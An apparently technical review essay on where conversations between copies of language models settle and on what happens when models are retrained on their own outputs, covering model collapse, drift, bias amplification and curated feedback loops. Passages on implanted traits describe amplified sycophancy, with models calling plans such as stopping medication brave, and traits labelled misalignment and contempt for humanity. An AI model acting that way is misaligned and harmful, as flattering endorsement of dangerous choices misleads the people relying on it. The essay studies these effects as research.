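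It is less certain that these endpoints are attractors. If they were, conversations that started on different topics should have moved closer together. They did for three models but moved further apart for five (the self-play runs included an eighth model, Claude Opus). The study also reports that every model's endpoints stay separate from those of the nearest other model, but the ratio behind this finding can never fall below one, the threshold for passing. It is safer to conclude that each model has a recognisable style late in its conversations than that its conversations converge on a single endpoint.

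To measure influence, the researchers compared where a model ended with a partner and where it ended alone. Let *s*_A and *s*_B be the self-play endpoints of models A and B on one topic, and let *m*_A be A's endpoint when it debates B. The pull on A is

$$\alpha_A = \frac{(m_A - s_A)\cdot(s_B - s_A)}{\lVert s_B - s_A\rVert^2}$$

The pull on A is the fraction of the distance from its own endpoint to B's that A moved. If A alone ends at 0 on some scale, B alone ends at 10, and A ends at 3 in conversation with B, the pull on A is 0.3. If B moves from 10 to 4 in the same conversation, the pull on B is 0.6, and A dominates by the difference, 0.3.

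Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku's largest lead was 0.54, over Nvidia's Nemotron. But the distance between two models' endpoints was on average only 24% smaller in mixed play than in self-play, because the models also moved in directions unrelated to the line between them. Most of that sideways movement was no larger than the ordinary variation between topics.

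Part of every pull is also a statistical artefact. If A's solo endpoint happens to be unusually far from B's, almost any second conversation will end closer to B's, even if B has no influence. This artefact doesn't easily explain Haiku's low figure, which the researchers' scores for particular habits also support.

A judge model scored how much each message commented on the conversation itself, from 0 to 1. In Haiku's self-play, the score rose from 0.07 in the early turns to 0.48 in the late ones. Other models scored 0.15 higher on average when talking to Haiku than in their own self-play. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two models had tested their agreement or only reinforced it, and Gemini Flash Lite soon made similar remarks. These results fit well with Anthropic's finding, from a different set-up, that half of Haiku 4.5's free conversations were about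 the conversation itself. By contrast, Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini raised flattery most in their partners.

The models picked up each other's opinions less than each other's style. Some softened the position the researchers had assigned them, but Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout.

### A catalogue of end states

The widest comparison is an informal 2026 Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. It covers many more models, with five openings and 30 turns each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned open invitations into governance frameworks, which it then refined over many versions. When the topic was climbing, it began with ordinary advice and ended by repeating "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale". Grok drifted into word salad. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye, exchanged several blank messages, wrote that the silence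 had become a loop too, and said goodbye again.

The post also follows OLMo, an open model whose developers publish versions saved during training. Early in SFT, the copies sent each other identical offers of help with ever longer chains of postscripts. At SFT step 6,000, each of the five conversations ended up repeating two messages word for word. After DPO, the same test produced programming tutorials and fantasy stories whose plots advanced. Early in the reinforcement learning stage, the conversations covered physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300, four of the five consisted of meditative fragments such as "Just being. Together."

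Five conversations are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If four of the five end the same way, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 28% to 99%. Even if all five do, the true rate could be just below one half. With Anthropic's 200 conversations, an observed rate of 55% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that models differ widely, but weak evidence of how often any one model reaches a given state.

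Readers disputed some of the entries. In one conversation, a copy of Opus 4.5 said it had been a human all along. One reader pointed out that the message began with "Human:", a label that Claude models often associate with their chat format, and argued that the model had slipped into completing a transcript. The post's author replied that this had happened only once. Other readers objected that all five openings sound like invitations to a retreat, which could encourage spiritual replies.

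Another 2026 post, *Mapping LLM attractor states*, shows how much the input can matter. Bricknell sorted DeepSeek V3's states into clusters and found a "sensual / embodied" one. About 20% of the input conversations had been close to pornographic. Using the same procedure, Bricknell found no such cluster in Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Why conversations settle

The simplest explanation is that a small leaning compounds with every turn. If each reply is 10% more effusive than the message it answers, effusiveness roughly doubles in seven turns and grows seventeenfold in thirty. That would explain why Opus 4's conversations reached bliss when they ran to 30 turns but not when the copies could stop at about turn seven. A researcher can easily test this without running whole conversations, by writing messages at several levels of warmth, putting each one in a fresh chat, and checking whether the replies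 are warmer. If they aren't, any amplification must come from the accumulated history.

*models have some pretty funny attractor states* suggests another mechanism. A long, strange conversation may be so unlike the chat training that the model falls back on the behaviour of its base model, which is prone to repetition. If so, the base model should produce similar text when it continues the same transcript, and further chat training should change the endings little. The OLMo results are evidence against this as a general explanation, because the endings changed completely between SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. GPT-5.2's frameworks and Mythos Preview's lucid complaints don't look like a base model's repetition either. The mechanism could still explain the stage at which both copies send the same sentence back and forth.

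The endings may instead exaggerate the persona that training gave each model. If so, each end state should appear in a milder form in ordinary use. Some evidence supports this. Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, and GPT-5.2 kept its style when the subject was climbing. In one test, the prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks or decision trees. The conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the model was again offering a menu of options that led to a recommended action. A decisive comparison would train two different personas from one base model and run both through the same openings.

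The last candidate explanation is that nothing enters the conversation from outside. A person brings a deadline, a new fact or a change of mind, while two copies of a model have only what they have already written. Anthropic observed that Claude models sometimes began by inventing a small task but abandoned it within a few turns. In a different setting, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift from a user's instructions levels off over a long exchange, and that reminders of the goal reduce the level at which it settles. Having a task doesn't always prevent the bliss, which still appeared in 13% of audits.

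Asking one copy to play a user is a poor test of whether conversations settle for lack of outside information, because both speakers are still the same model. In the catalogue's trial with Grok, a question about spreadsheets turned into shouted updates on fantasy football and video-game bosses. A better test would insert an unrelated news item every few turns in some conversations, and an equally long passage written by the model itself in others. If only the news keeps the conversation moving, outside information was missing, but if both do, any interruption is enough.

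These explanations are compatible. The differences between models suggest that training sets the direction, and the gradual build-up suggests that repeated replies move the conversation much further that way than a single answer would. Nobody has yet run tests to measure how much each contributes.

### Ending somewhere is not the same as preferring it

Anthropic reported the bliss conversations as part of an assessment of Opus 4's possible welfare, and readers could easily take them as evidence of what the model prefers when nobody is asking it for anything. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 the transcripts, its responses described the conversations as positive and expressed a desire for such interactions to continue.

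That description is weak evidence, because a model trained to be warm might approve of many other transcripts too. The comparison needs transcripts with different endings. The copies' behaviour when they could stop is more informative. They usually stopped before reaching bliss, which is odd if bliss was the goal. However, this result is not conclusive, because giving them the ability to stop may have prompted them to use it.

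The state where a conversation between copies of a model settles isn't necessarily one the model prefers. Mythos Preview is the clearest example. Its copies kept trying to end the conversation but couldn't, because each goodbye invited a polite answer.

A test for a preference has to give the model alternatives. In another part of the Opus 4 assessment, Anthropic presented pairs of tasks and told the model to do whichever it preferred. Some options amounted to doing nothing, and 87% of the harmful tasks ranked below this baseline. Researchers could use the same method to let the model choose between continuing a blissful conversation, starting a new topic and stopping, with the order of the options shuffled. A consistent choice would be evidence of a preference in the behavioural sense, but not of any feeling behind it.

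### Running the test

As with rewriting chains, each opening needs many runs. The openings should include dull ones ("This is a test of automated replies") and concrete topics as well as invitations to explore freely. Results should be reported separately for each, because a single average over all openings would hide the problem that Bricknell ran into.

Pairing different models helps show which one a pattern comes from. If remarks about the conversation itself appear whenever Haiku takes part and rarely otherwise, they come from Haiku. Each model should speak first in some of the conversations. Mixed pairs can still get stuck. For example, Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour and ended by exchanging rows of symbols.

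Measuring repetition requires at least two metrics, one for wording and one for meaning. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, the overlap in wording between consecutive turns rose to between 0.67 and 0.85 (out of 1) for the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models but only to about 0.2 for Claude and Grok. Meanwhile, similarity in meaning often stayed flat or fell. A check for exact repeats would also miss OLMo's farewells, which expressed the same sentiment in different words at every turn.

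File compression gives a quick estimate of how repetitive the wording is, because repetitive text shrinks more. A reader who compressed the catalogue's transcripts found that transcripts from six mixed pairs shrank to between a third and a quarter of their size, while GPT-5.2's conversations with itself shrank to about an eleventh. Such comparisons need transcripts of equal length, since longer texts usually compress better. Comparing each message with the one two turns earlier also helps detect two-step cycles, in which consecutive messages never match.

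## Retraining a model on its own outputs

A conversation between two copies of a model can change a lot as it goes on, but the next one starts with the same model. Retraining carries changes forward because each new model learns from text the previous one wrote. If nobody rates or filters that text, only transmission bias and drift can make a pattern spread or disappear. The size of these effects matters because changes that would have happened anyway may otherwise be attributed to user feedback.

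### What chance alone does

The standard model of drift comes from the population geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher. In its simplest form, each round has *N* outputs, and every new output is a perfect copy of one picked at random from the round before, so no pattern has an advantage.

In this model, a pattern's chance of spreading to every output equals its starting share. Random copying leaves the expected share unchanged, but the actual share fluctuates until it reaches 0% or 100%, where it stays. If the pattern reaches 100% with probability *P*, its expected final share is also *P*, so *P* must equal its starting share. A joke that appears in 5% of answers therefore has a 5% chance of ending up in all of them and a 95% chance of disappearing.

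Rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a joke appears in 0.1% of a model's answers, and each round of retraining uses a sample of 1,000 answers. The chance that the first sample doesn't contain the joke is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After ten rounds, the joke has disappeared in about 84% of runs. In the other 16%, its share averages about 0.6%, because the average over all runs is still 0.1%. Someone who looked only at the runs where the joke survived would see a sixfold increase and might wrongly conclude that retraining tends to make the joke more common.

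Common patterns are much less likely to disappear. If a joke appears in 10% of answers, that share typically changes by about one percentage point per round. Overall variety, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ, shrinks by 1/*N* per round, where *N* is the number of outputs per round. Over ten rounds of 1,000 outputs, that is a 1% loss. If a loop with thousands of outputs loses much of its variety in ten rounds, drift is probably not the main cause.

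Unlike this baseline, language models can bring back a lost pattern, because they can write things that were not in their latest training batch. They also copy some patterns better than others. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) describes similar models of competing grammars in which learners may favour one grammar over another.

### Model collapse, and why keeping old data helps

In 2023 and 2024, Shumailov and colleagues made "model collapse" a widely discussed concern. They showed that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' outputs lose rare content and then variety in general. In their simplest example, a program fits a bell curve to some numbers, draws the same quantity of new numbers from the curve, fits another curve to those, and repeats the process. The width of the curve shrinks towards zero.

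Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove a version of this in which the average squared error in the estimated variance grows without limit over the rounds, even though almost every individual chain ends with a variance near zero. The average error grows because a few chains have enormous variances. With 100 numbers per round, the typical variance falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 rounds, while the average variance stays the same.

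These results assume that each new batch replaces the old one. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens if the batches accumulate instead. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and they trained a new model either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

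When each round's outputs replaced the earlier training data, the models' error on unseen stories kept rising. By the eighth round, one model was writing phrases like "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the outputs were added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. This held for models from 9 million to 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even model-written data was protective when it came from outside the retraining loop.

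Accumulating data also gives later models more to train on, which might have explained the difference. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore ran a version that replaced the data but made each new dataset as large as the accumulated one. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

Accumulating data keeps the error bounded because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. In round *i*, the newest batch is 1/*i* of the data, so its random errors move the model 1/*i* as far and add 1/*i*² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the full amount, and the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the replacement batches keep getting larger, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the bound for linear regression, not for language models,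 but it matches the language model results.

A bounded error can still be noticeable. In an experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites evidence that a model trained on the accumulated data can be worse than one trained only on the original data.

### When a bias stays put

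A low error on unseen text does not guarantee that a particular bias stays the same. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow when people and models both keep adding examples to a growing dataset. Suppose each round adds *m* examples from people and *k* from the latest model, and that a model's outputs are always more biased than its training data by an amount δ. Let *b* be the excess bias at which the dataset settles. New examples must then have the same average excess as the old ones:

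$$b=\frac{k}{m+k}\,(b+\delta)$$

Solving this gives *b* = δ*k*/*m*, and the model's own excess is *b* + δ, or

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Taori and Hashimoto prove this upper limit on the bias. If models write 80% of the new examples, the limit is five times δ. If people write none of them, the formula gives no limit.

The size of δ depends heavily on how the model picks its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of hospital staff in which nothing distinguishes doctors from nurses, with two-thirds labelled as nurses. A model that always picks the most probable label will label every new photo as a nurse. If there are as many new photos as old ones, the share labelled as nurses across both sets rises from 67% to 83%. If the model instead draws labels at random in proportion to their probability, the share stays at 67%. Griffiths and Kalish found the same contrast between learners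 who pick the best hypothesis and learners who sample one.

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, behaved much like this when it completed sentences from the web over repeated rounds of training. The dataset began with human text and kept growing, and GPT-2 wrote 80% of the examples added in each round. Taori and Hashimoto compared nucleus sampling, which draws tokens at random but ignores the least likely ones, with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation. The number of quotation marks per output, a rough sign of repetitive text, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic outputs fell from 14.5% to 11.5% with beam search and stayed at 14.5% with nucleus sampling. The human text was 23% toxic, so beam search amplified GPT-2's existing bias towards less toxic text.

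### How the human data change the outcome

The studies so far mostly used one dataset each, but Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared several human datasets in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*. In each of 20 rounds, they fine-tuned a fresh model, picked from four small ones, on a growing pool of human and model-written posts. On one collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when models wrote a sixteenth of the new posts. Both fell more at an eighth and at a quarter, and the decline levelled off at about a half. Quality and variety fell less on other datasets, such as tweets by US senators.

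To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Clusters with higher quality and a wider range of meanings tended to lose less. Surprisingly, clusters with more varied wording tended to lose more. However, the study measures variety of wording with Self-BLEU, a score that rises as texts become more alike. If the analysis used the raw score, clusters with more varied wording actually tended to lose less.

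They also trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. Of 21 statistically significant effects, only three linked the properties of one site's text to the quality of another's, for instance the properties of tweets to the quality of Wikipedia text. The analysis tested 72 such links, so chance alone would produce three or four significant ones at the usual 5% threshold. At least in these small models, a decline in one kind of text apparently doesn't spread much to others.

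When the senators' tweets were strongly left-wing or right-wing, retraining moved the generated tweets towards the middle. When the senators' tweets leaned moderately left, the lean grew, and when they leaned moderately right, it reversed. Kovač and colleagues treat these as three regimes, but a single attractor slightly to the left of neutral would produce all of them. It would pull extreme tweets inwards from both sides, mildly left-wing tweets further left, and mildly right-wing tweets past neutral to the left. On this reading, whether retraining amplifies bias depends on which side of the attractor the data start.

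### Model collapse as cultural evolution

In a ten-round experiment, Guo and colleagues compared no filter, a random filter and a quality filter, and examined which parts of language collapse first. Without a filter, the rarest quarter of grammatical constructions kept 32% of its original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was Anna who called" disappeared early, while plain subject-verb-object sentences lasted. Regular forms such as "wringed" replaced irregular verb forms.

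Guo and colleagues' main result concerns compositionality, the tendency of sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures. Without a filter, the correlation they used to measure it rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third round and then fell to 0.31. The random filter made almost no difference (0.33), but the quality filter kept the correlation at 0.48. They interpret this using Kirby's explanation of human language, in which repeated learning favours patterns that are easy to learn, and only a need to communicate stops those patterns from becoming useless.

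The random filter's result is what we would expect from drift, since cutting 50,000 passages to 35,000 barely increases sampling error. But drift doesn't explain the loss of rare constructions. A construction that appeared in one passage in 1,000 would have only about a 0.02% chance of being lost through drift in ten rounds. The sampling settings are a more likely cause. The models used a temperature of 0.8, which favours probable tokens, and nucleus sampling, which cut off the least probable 5% of the distribution at every step. Both settings suppress rare wording in every round. The final text was more varied at a temperature of 1.0 and less varied at 0.5.

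Several of the reported statistics are inconsistent with each other. The Zipf exponent describes how steeply word frequency drops from the most common word to the rarest, so a lower exponent means that common words dominate less. Taken alone, a falling exponent suggests that the vocabulary broadened, but Guo and colleagues take it as a sign that the vocabulary narrowed.

The effect sizes are also inconsistent with the spread between runs. In the tenth round, all five runs had compositionality scores between 0.29 and 0.33. If the runs varied that little at the peak too, the fall from 0.47 to 0.31 would be about nine standard deviations, but the reported effect size is 1.87. The paper reports a Bayes factor of 247 for this effect, meaning the data are 247 times as probable if the effect is real as if it is not. With five runs, an effect size of 1.87 could support a Bayes factor of about ten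 at most. All six bootstrap confidence intervals are exactly symmetric, which is rare for the method the paper names.

One prediction also changed. A summary table lists as confirmed the prediction that syntactic constructions will disappear before morphological ones such as the passive, but the morphological ones disappeared first.

The main finding could still be right despite these problems. A filter that rewards clear content could well slow the decline, and a random filter could well have no effect. But the exact numbers are tentative until somebody reruns the experiment, which is feasible because the code is public.

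### Implanted traits mostly persist or fade

People often worry less about general decline than about a specific trait, such as flattery, that grows with each round of retraining. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, like pressing a lift button that is already lit.

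They implanted one of seven traits in a model by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples. The traits were mystical bliss, harmful advice ("misalignment"), hopelessness, superstitious faith in luck, sycophancy, pessimism about the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, and contempt for humanity. This seed model wrote new examples, the next model trained on them, and so on. GPT-4o mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100, once for the strength of the trait and once for coherence. If *s*(*M*) is a model's average trait score, a run counts as amplification when

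$$\max_{j\ge 4}\,\bigl[s(M_j)-s(M_{\text{seed}})\bigr]\ge 15$$

To pass, a trait must score at least 15 points higher than in the seed model at some point from the fourth cycle on. One such score is enough, so the test is lenient about what counts as amplification. However, a trait that starts above 85 can never pass.

In the SFT experiments, models answered ordinary requests for advice, and each cycle restarted from the original weights. Traits sometimes grew stronger, but this depended on tiny details of the setup. The belief in luck grew when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each cycle passed 30 or 40 to the next. With 26 seed examples, it fell to almost nothing by the sixth cycle. When cycles passed on 250 or 1,000 examples, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some longer runs it lasted for 20 cycles without growing.

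The next set of experiments used free-form documents instead of chat answers, to resemble text a crawler might collect. Each document began with a neutral line such as "Teenager wins national science competition". Across four models and three traits, 12 of 270 runs showed amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. In the misalignment and bliss runs that Roe and colleagues highlight, the trait grew when each cycle passed on 30 documents but not when it passed on 50.

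Drift would produce a similar pattern. If half of a model's outputs show a trait, a sample of 30 will miss the true share by about nine percentage points in a typical round, and a sample of 1,000 by less than two. Small samples therefore make the trait more common in some runs and less common in others, while large samples keep its share about the same.

Roe and colleagues then used new random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) to repeat SFT runs that had amplified. With the same seed model, 43 of 170 repeats amplified again, compared with one of 170 when they also retrained the seed model. Some failures were to be expected, because runs picked for an extreme result tend to be less extreme when repeated.

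Success rates differed greatly between traits. Hopelessness returned in 36 of its 60 repeats, compared with 7 of 110 for all other traits combined. Growth is unlikely to have occurred that often from the same seed models by chance alone, so something about those models probably favoured it. The retrained seed models are also a weaker test than they appear, because many never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 training examples was enough to take a seed model from barely showing the trait to showing it strongly.

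Traits that did grow often ruined the text. The model with the strongest luck trait wrote little but lucky emoji, and those with amplified hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry". Roe and colleagues see this as a natural safeguard, since users and developers would notice the damage. Sycophancy is a worrying exception. Models with amplified sycophancy fell back on stock phrases of praise but stayed fluent, so a coherence check would miss much of the problem. They called plans such as stopping medication brave and never advised against them.

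### Why DPO amplified traits when the weights carried over

The DPO experiments simulate users who always prefer the newer model. In each cycle, the preferred answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This is therefore selection rather than plain copying, even though no real users rated the answers.

When each training cycle started from the previous cycle's weights, bliss and the belief in luck grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. Contempt for humanity grew moderately, and misalignment grew only a little. Coherence mostly stayed high, although sentences became much shorter. When each cycle restarted from the original weights, traits mostly stayed level or faded.

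A simplified example shows how the starting weights can matter this much. Suppose 10% of a model's answers mention luck, so the odds are 1 to 9, and one cycle of DPO can at most triple the odds. If each cycle continues from the last, the share can rise from 10% to 25%, 50%, 75% and then 90%. If each cycle restarts from the original weights, the share can't exceed 25%. The newer training answers may mention luck more often, but the model gets only one cycle of training on them. The KL penalty doesn't prevent the build-up, because its reference in these experiments was the model at the start of each cycle.

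Restarting from the original model does not always prevent a trait from growing, however. In theory, DPO that runs to completion moves the log-odds of a trait by 1/β times the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. With β at 0.1, even a restarted model would end up ten times as far from the original as the answers it learned from. Short training runs presumably stop well before that point. This would explain the one exception that Roe and colleagues found, in which restarted models gained some of the trait when the learning rate stayed constant and each cycle used a large dataset. Both conditions let training go further. The gain stopped after the second cycle.

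Continuing from the last weights is also not enough to cause amplification. When Roe and colleagues trained a single model on its own documents without restarting, no trait grew significantly. Hopelessness under SFT amplified slightly less often in repeats that carried the weights over (16 of 30) than in repeats that restarted (20 of 30). The evidence points to a preference that pushes the model in the same direction every cycle while the weights keep each change. This is a narrower cause than continual post-training in general, which Roe and colleagues blame.

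### Why other work predicts amplification

Ren and colleagues proved that repetition must amplify a bias, and an experiment with GPT-2 seems to support this. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US news articles, split equally among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A classifier rated 53.7% of the articles it then generated as right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% after six rounds of training the model on its own articles, and then levelled off.

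Unlike the models in Roe and colleagues' study, GPT-2 generated its articles deterministically, with no random draws. The theorem likewise assumes learners who always pick the most probable hypothesis. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis suggests that biases grow when outputs are chosen this way.

Another difference, which may matter more, is that the theorem concerns biases a model already has. Before GPT-2 saw any of the articles, the classifier rated 46.8% of its output as right-leaning and about 5% as left-leaning. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model hardly showed, such as mystical bliss, and then usually restarted from that original model. Both results would fit a theory in which repeated training pulls a model towards its own prior, because GPT-2's lean should then grow and the implanted bliss should fade.

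Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, help separate these explanations because they studied an existing bias in a model that sampled its words. They trained a small Qwen model on short biographies and measured how unevenly it recognised men's and women's occupations. The gap was 13.2 after training on human biographies. They then had the model complete biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained new models on the results, restarting training each round. After five rounds the gap was 17.9, so an existing bias can grow even with sampling and restarts. But the gap had already reached 17.5 after one round and mostly stayed near there, so the bias seems to have settled at a new level rather than kept growing.

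A direct test would compare an existing tendency with an implanted one in the same model, retraining it separately on sampled outputs and on its most probable outputs. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

### Choices for a designer

Keeping the old data in a retraining loop is usually safer than discarding it. A rare joke in the original data then cannot be lost by chance, and random errors from later rounds matter less and less. But accumulation does not remove a bias that the model adds in every round. Wang and colleagues tested accumulation alongside two other remedies and found that political bias could keep growing even when text quality did not decline. Taori and Hashimoto's formula suggests also adding fresh reference data in each round, because their limit depends on *m*, the amount of such data.

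Each retraining cycle can restart from the original weights or continue from the latest ones. Restarting discards unwanted habits that exist only in the weights, but also discards useful learning and brings back the original model's biases. With preference training, Roe and colleagues' results support restarting, or at least limiting how many cycles build on one another. With plain imitation, the evidence is mixed. In Proskurina and colleagues' experiments, the gap reached 19.4 when they continued from the latest weights, compared with 17.9 when they restarted.

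Generating the biographies from three human examples instead of an opening reversed the result. The gap ended at 13.5 when the weights carried over and 18.9 when they did not. The smaller gap was not an improvement in fairness, because the continued model had also become worse at recognising occupations in general. Its score on a broad test of knowledge had fallen to 25%, the same as guessing. A bias measure can improve because a model performs equally badly for every group, so it needs an accuracy measure beside it. Averages can also hide problems. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that repeated instruction tuning polarises a model's competence instead of lowering it evenly.

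The last choice is how many outputs to pass on. For the average of a bell curve, Xu and colleagues show that the squared error after many rounds is 1/*n* from the original *n* data points plus 1/*n*ₜ for each later batch of size *n*ₜ. This total grows without limit if the batches stay the same size, but never exceeds 2/*n* if each batch is twice as large as the last. In general, keeping the error bounded requires batch sizes to grow faster than in proportion to the number of rounds, and faster still if the training method is biased. In a related result, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) shows that a chain of learners can preserve a language if each training session is slightly longer than the one before.

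Few developers plan for infinitely many rounds. For ten models in a row, nine model-written batches of constant size 10*n* give a total error of 1.9/*n*. This is slightly lower than with endless doubling, and it takes far fewer examples than doubling nine times. It matters more to avoid very small batches, like the 30-example ones that made traits erratic in Roe and colleagues' runs. But larger batches reduce only the role of chance, and they preserve unwanted traits as reliably as wanted ones. In the same experiments, bliss lasted only in the runs with the most data.

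## Calculating how far feedback moves a pattern

Larger batches limit the effect of chance, but people still prefer some outputs to others. The image generator Midjourney, for instance, answers each request with four pictures, and the user can ask for a larger version of one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from the pictures users chose. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this selection and training repeat for many rounds.

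### One round of retraining on winners

In each round, the model writes *K* candidate answers independently, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picked answers. Each answer *x* has a reward *r*(*x*), and the person picks candidate *k* with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_K)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry rule extended from two candidates to *K*. For two candidates, the rule converts a reward model's scores into each candidate's probability of winning.

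Suppose a metaphor appears in 2% of a model's answers, an answer with it beats an answer without it 60% of the time, and nothing else about the answers affects the choice. The odds of winning are 60 to 40, so *e*^*r* is 1.5 times as large for answers with the metaphor, and their reward *r* is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

With two candidates, an answer with the metaphor faces another such answer 2% of the time and wins half of those contests. It wins 60% of the rest, so it wins 59.8% overall. The average candidate wins 50%, so the metaphor's share grows by a factor of 0.598/0.5, from 2% to 2.39%.

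For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues multiply each answer's old probability by how much more often than average it gets picked:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\;\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(x_1)}+\dots+e^{r(x_{K-1})}}\right]$$

The average is over the *K* − 1 rivals, which also come from the current model. The factor can never exceed *K*, because an answer cannot do better than win every contest it enters. As *K* grows, the sum in the denominator, divided by *K*, settles at the model's average value of *e*^*r*, and the formula becomes

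$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The new distribution is proportional to the old one times the exponential of the reward. The metaphor's share becomes 0.02 × 1.5/1.01, or 2.97%. With Midjourney's four candidates, it would be 2.65%.

### After many rounds

With very many candidates, each round multiplies the metaphor's odds by the same 1.5. They start at 2 to 98 and are 57.7 times higher after ten rounds, which gives a share of 54%. With two candidates, the growth is slower:

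| Rounds | Two candidates | Very many candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 2.39% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 46.4% | 98.5% |

After *t* rounds of the many-candidate loop, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*tr*). RLHF with a KL penalty, if run to completion, makes it proportional to the reference probability times *e*^(*r*/β). Ten rounds of the loop therefore have the same effect as one RLHF run with β = 0.1, and a mild preference applied often enough moves a model as far as RLHF with a weak KL penalty. Ferbach and colleagues found this equivalence surprising because the retrained model is never given a reward or a rejected answer.

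Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*^*r* rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where *r*\* is the highest reward available. The variance in this bound shrinks to zero as the low-scoring answers disappear. In the limit, only answers with the highest reward remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the starting model. The loop destroys any variety that raters care about and, in theory, leaves the rest alone. If they like the metaphor equally well whether it is about gardens or the sea, the mix of gardens and sea stays as it was. With finite batches, drift would eventually erode that mix too.

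Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, extend the result to raters who differ from one another and choose inconsistently. They also show that an arbitrarily small change in the rewards can replace the end state with a completely different one. This matters less over realistic periods, because small advantages take effect slowly. If two metaphors start out equally common and one wins 50.1% of contests against the other, it eventually takes over, but it needs more than 1,100 rounds to reach 99%, even with very many candidates.

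### Adding reference data

Suppose a fraction α of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference source, such as human writing, and the rest are winners. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*^*r* still ends up higher than in the reference data, and that the model stays within a fixed KL distance of the reference if α is greater than (*K* − 1)/*K*. That means over half the data with two candidates and over three-quarters with four. Picking winners can multiply an answer's share by at most *K*, and only 1 − α of the new data are winners, so above this threshold no answer's share can keep multiplying. Zhao and colleagues show that under the same condition the loop converges to a single end state.

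They also give a formula for the end state with very many candidates. If the metaphor appears in 2% of the reference data, its final share is 71% when reference data make up a tenth of each round (α = 0.1), 42% at a fifth, 12% at a third and 3.8% at a half. The share drops steeply because, while the metaphor is rare, raters multiply its share by about 1.5 each round and dilution multiplies it by 1 − α. Once α exceeds one third, the metaphor can no longer grow by itself and depends on what the reference data supply.

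The proven threshold is stricter than this example needs. With two candidates, the theorem requires more than half of the data to be reference data, but the metaphor settles at 47% with only a tenth. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether loops below the threshold converge in general.

### Tests on images and text

Ferbach and colleagues' experiments used simple artificial datasets and small photographs. In the largest experiment, they trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the choice rule kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely an image was to show an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds.

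A second reward, the classifier's confidence in its best guess regardless of class, is closer to how unwanted patterns spread. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the output grew increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

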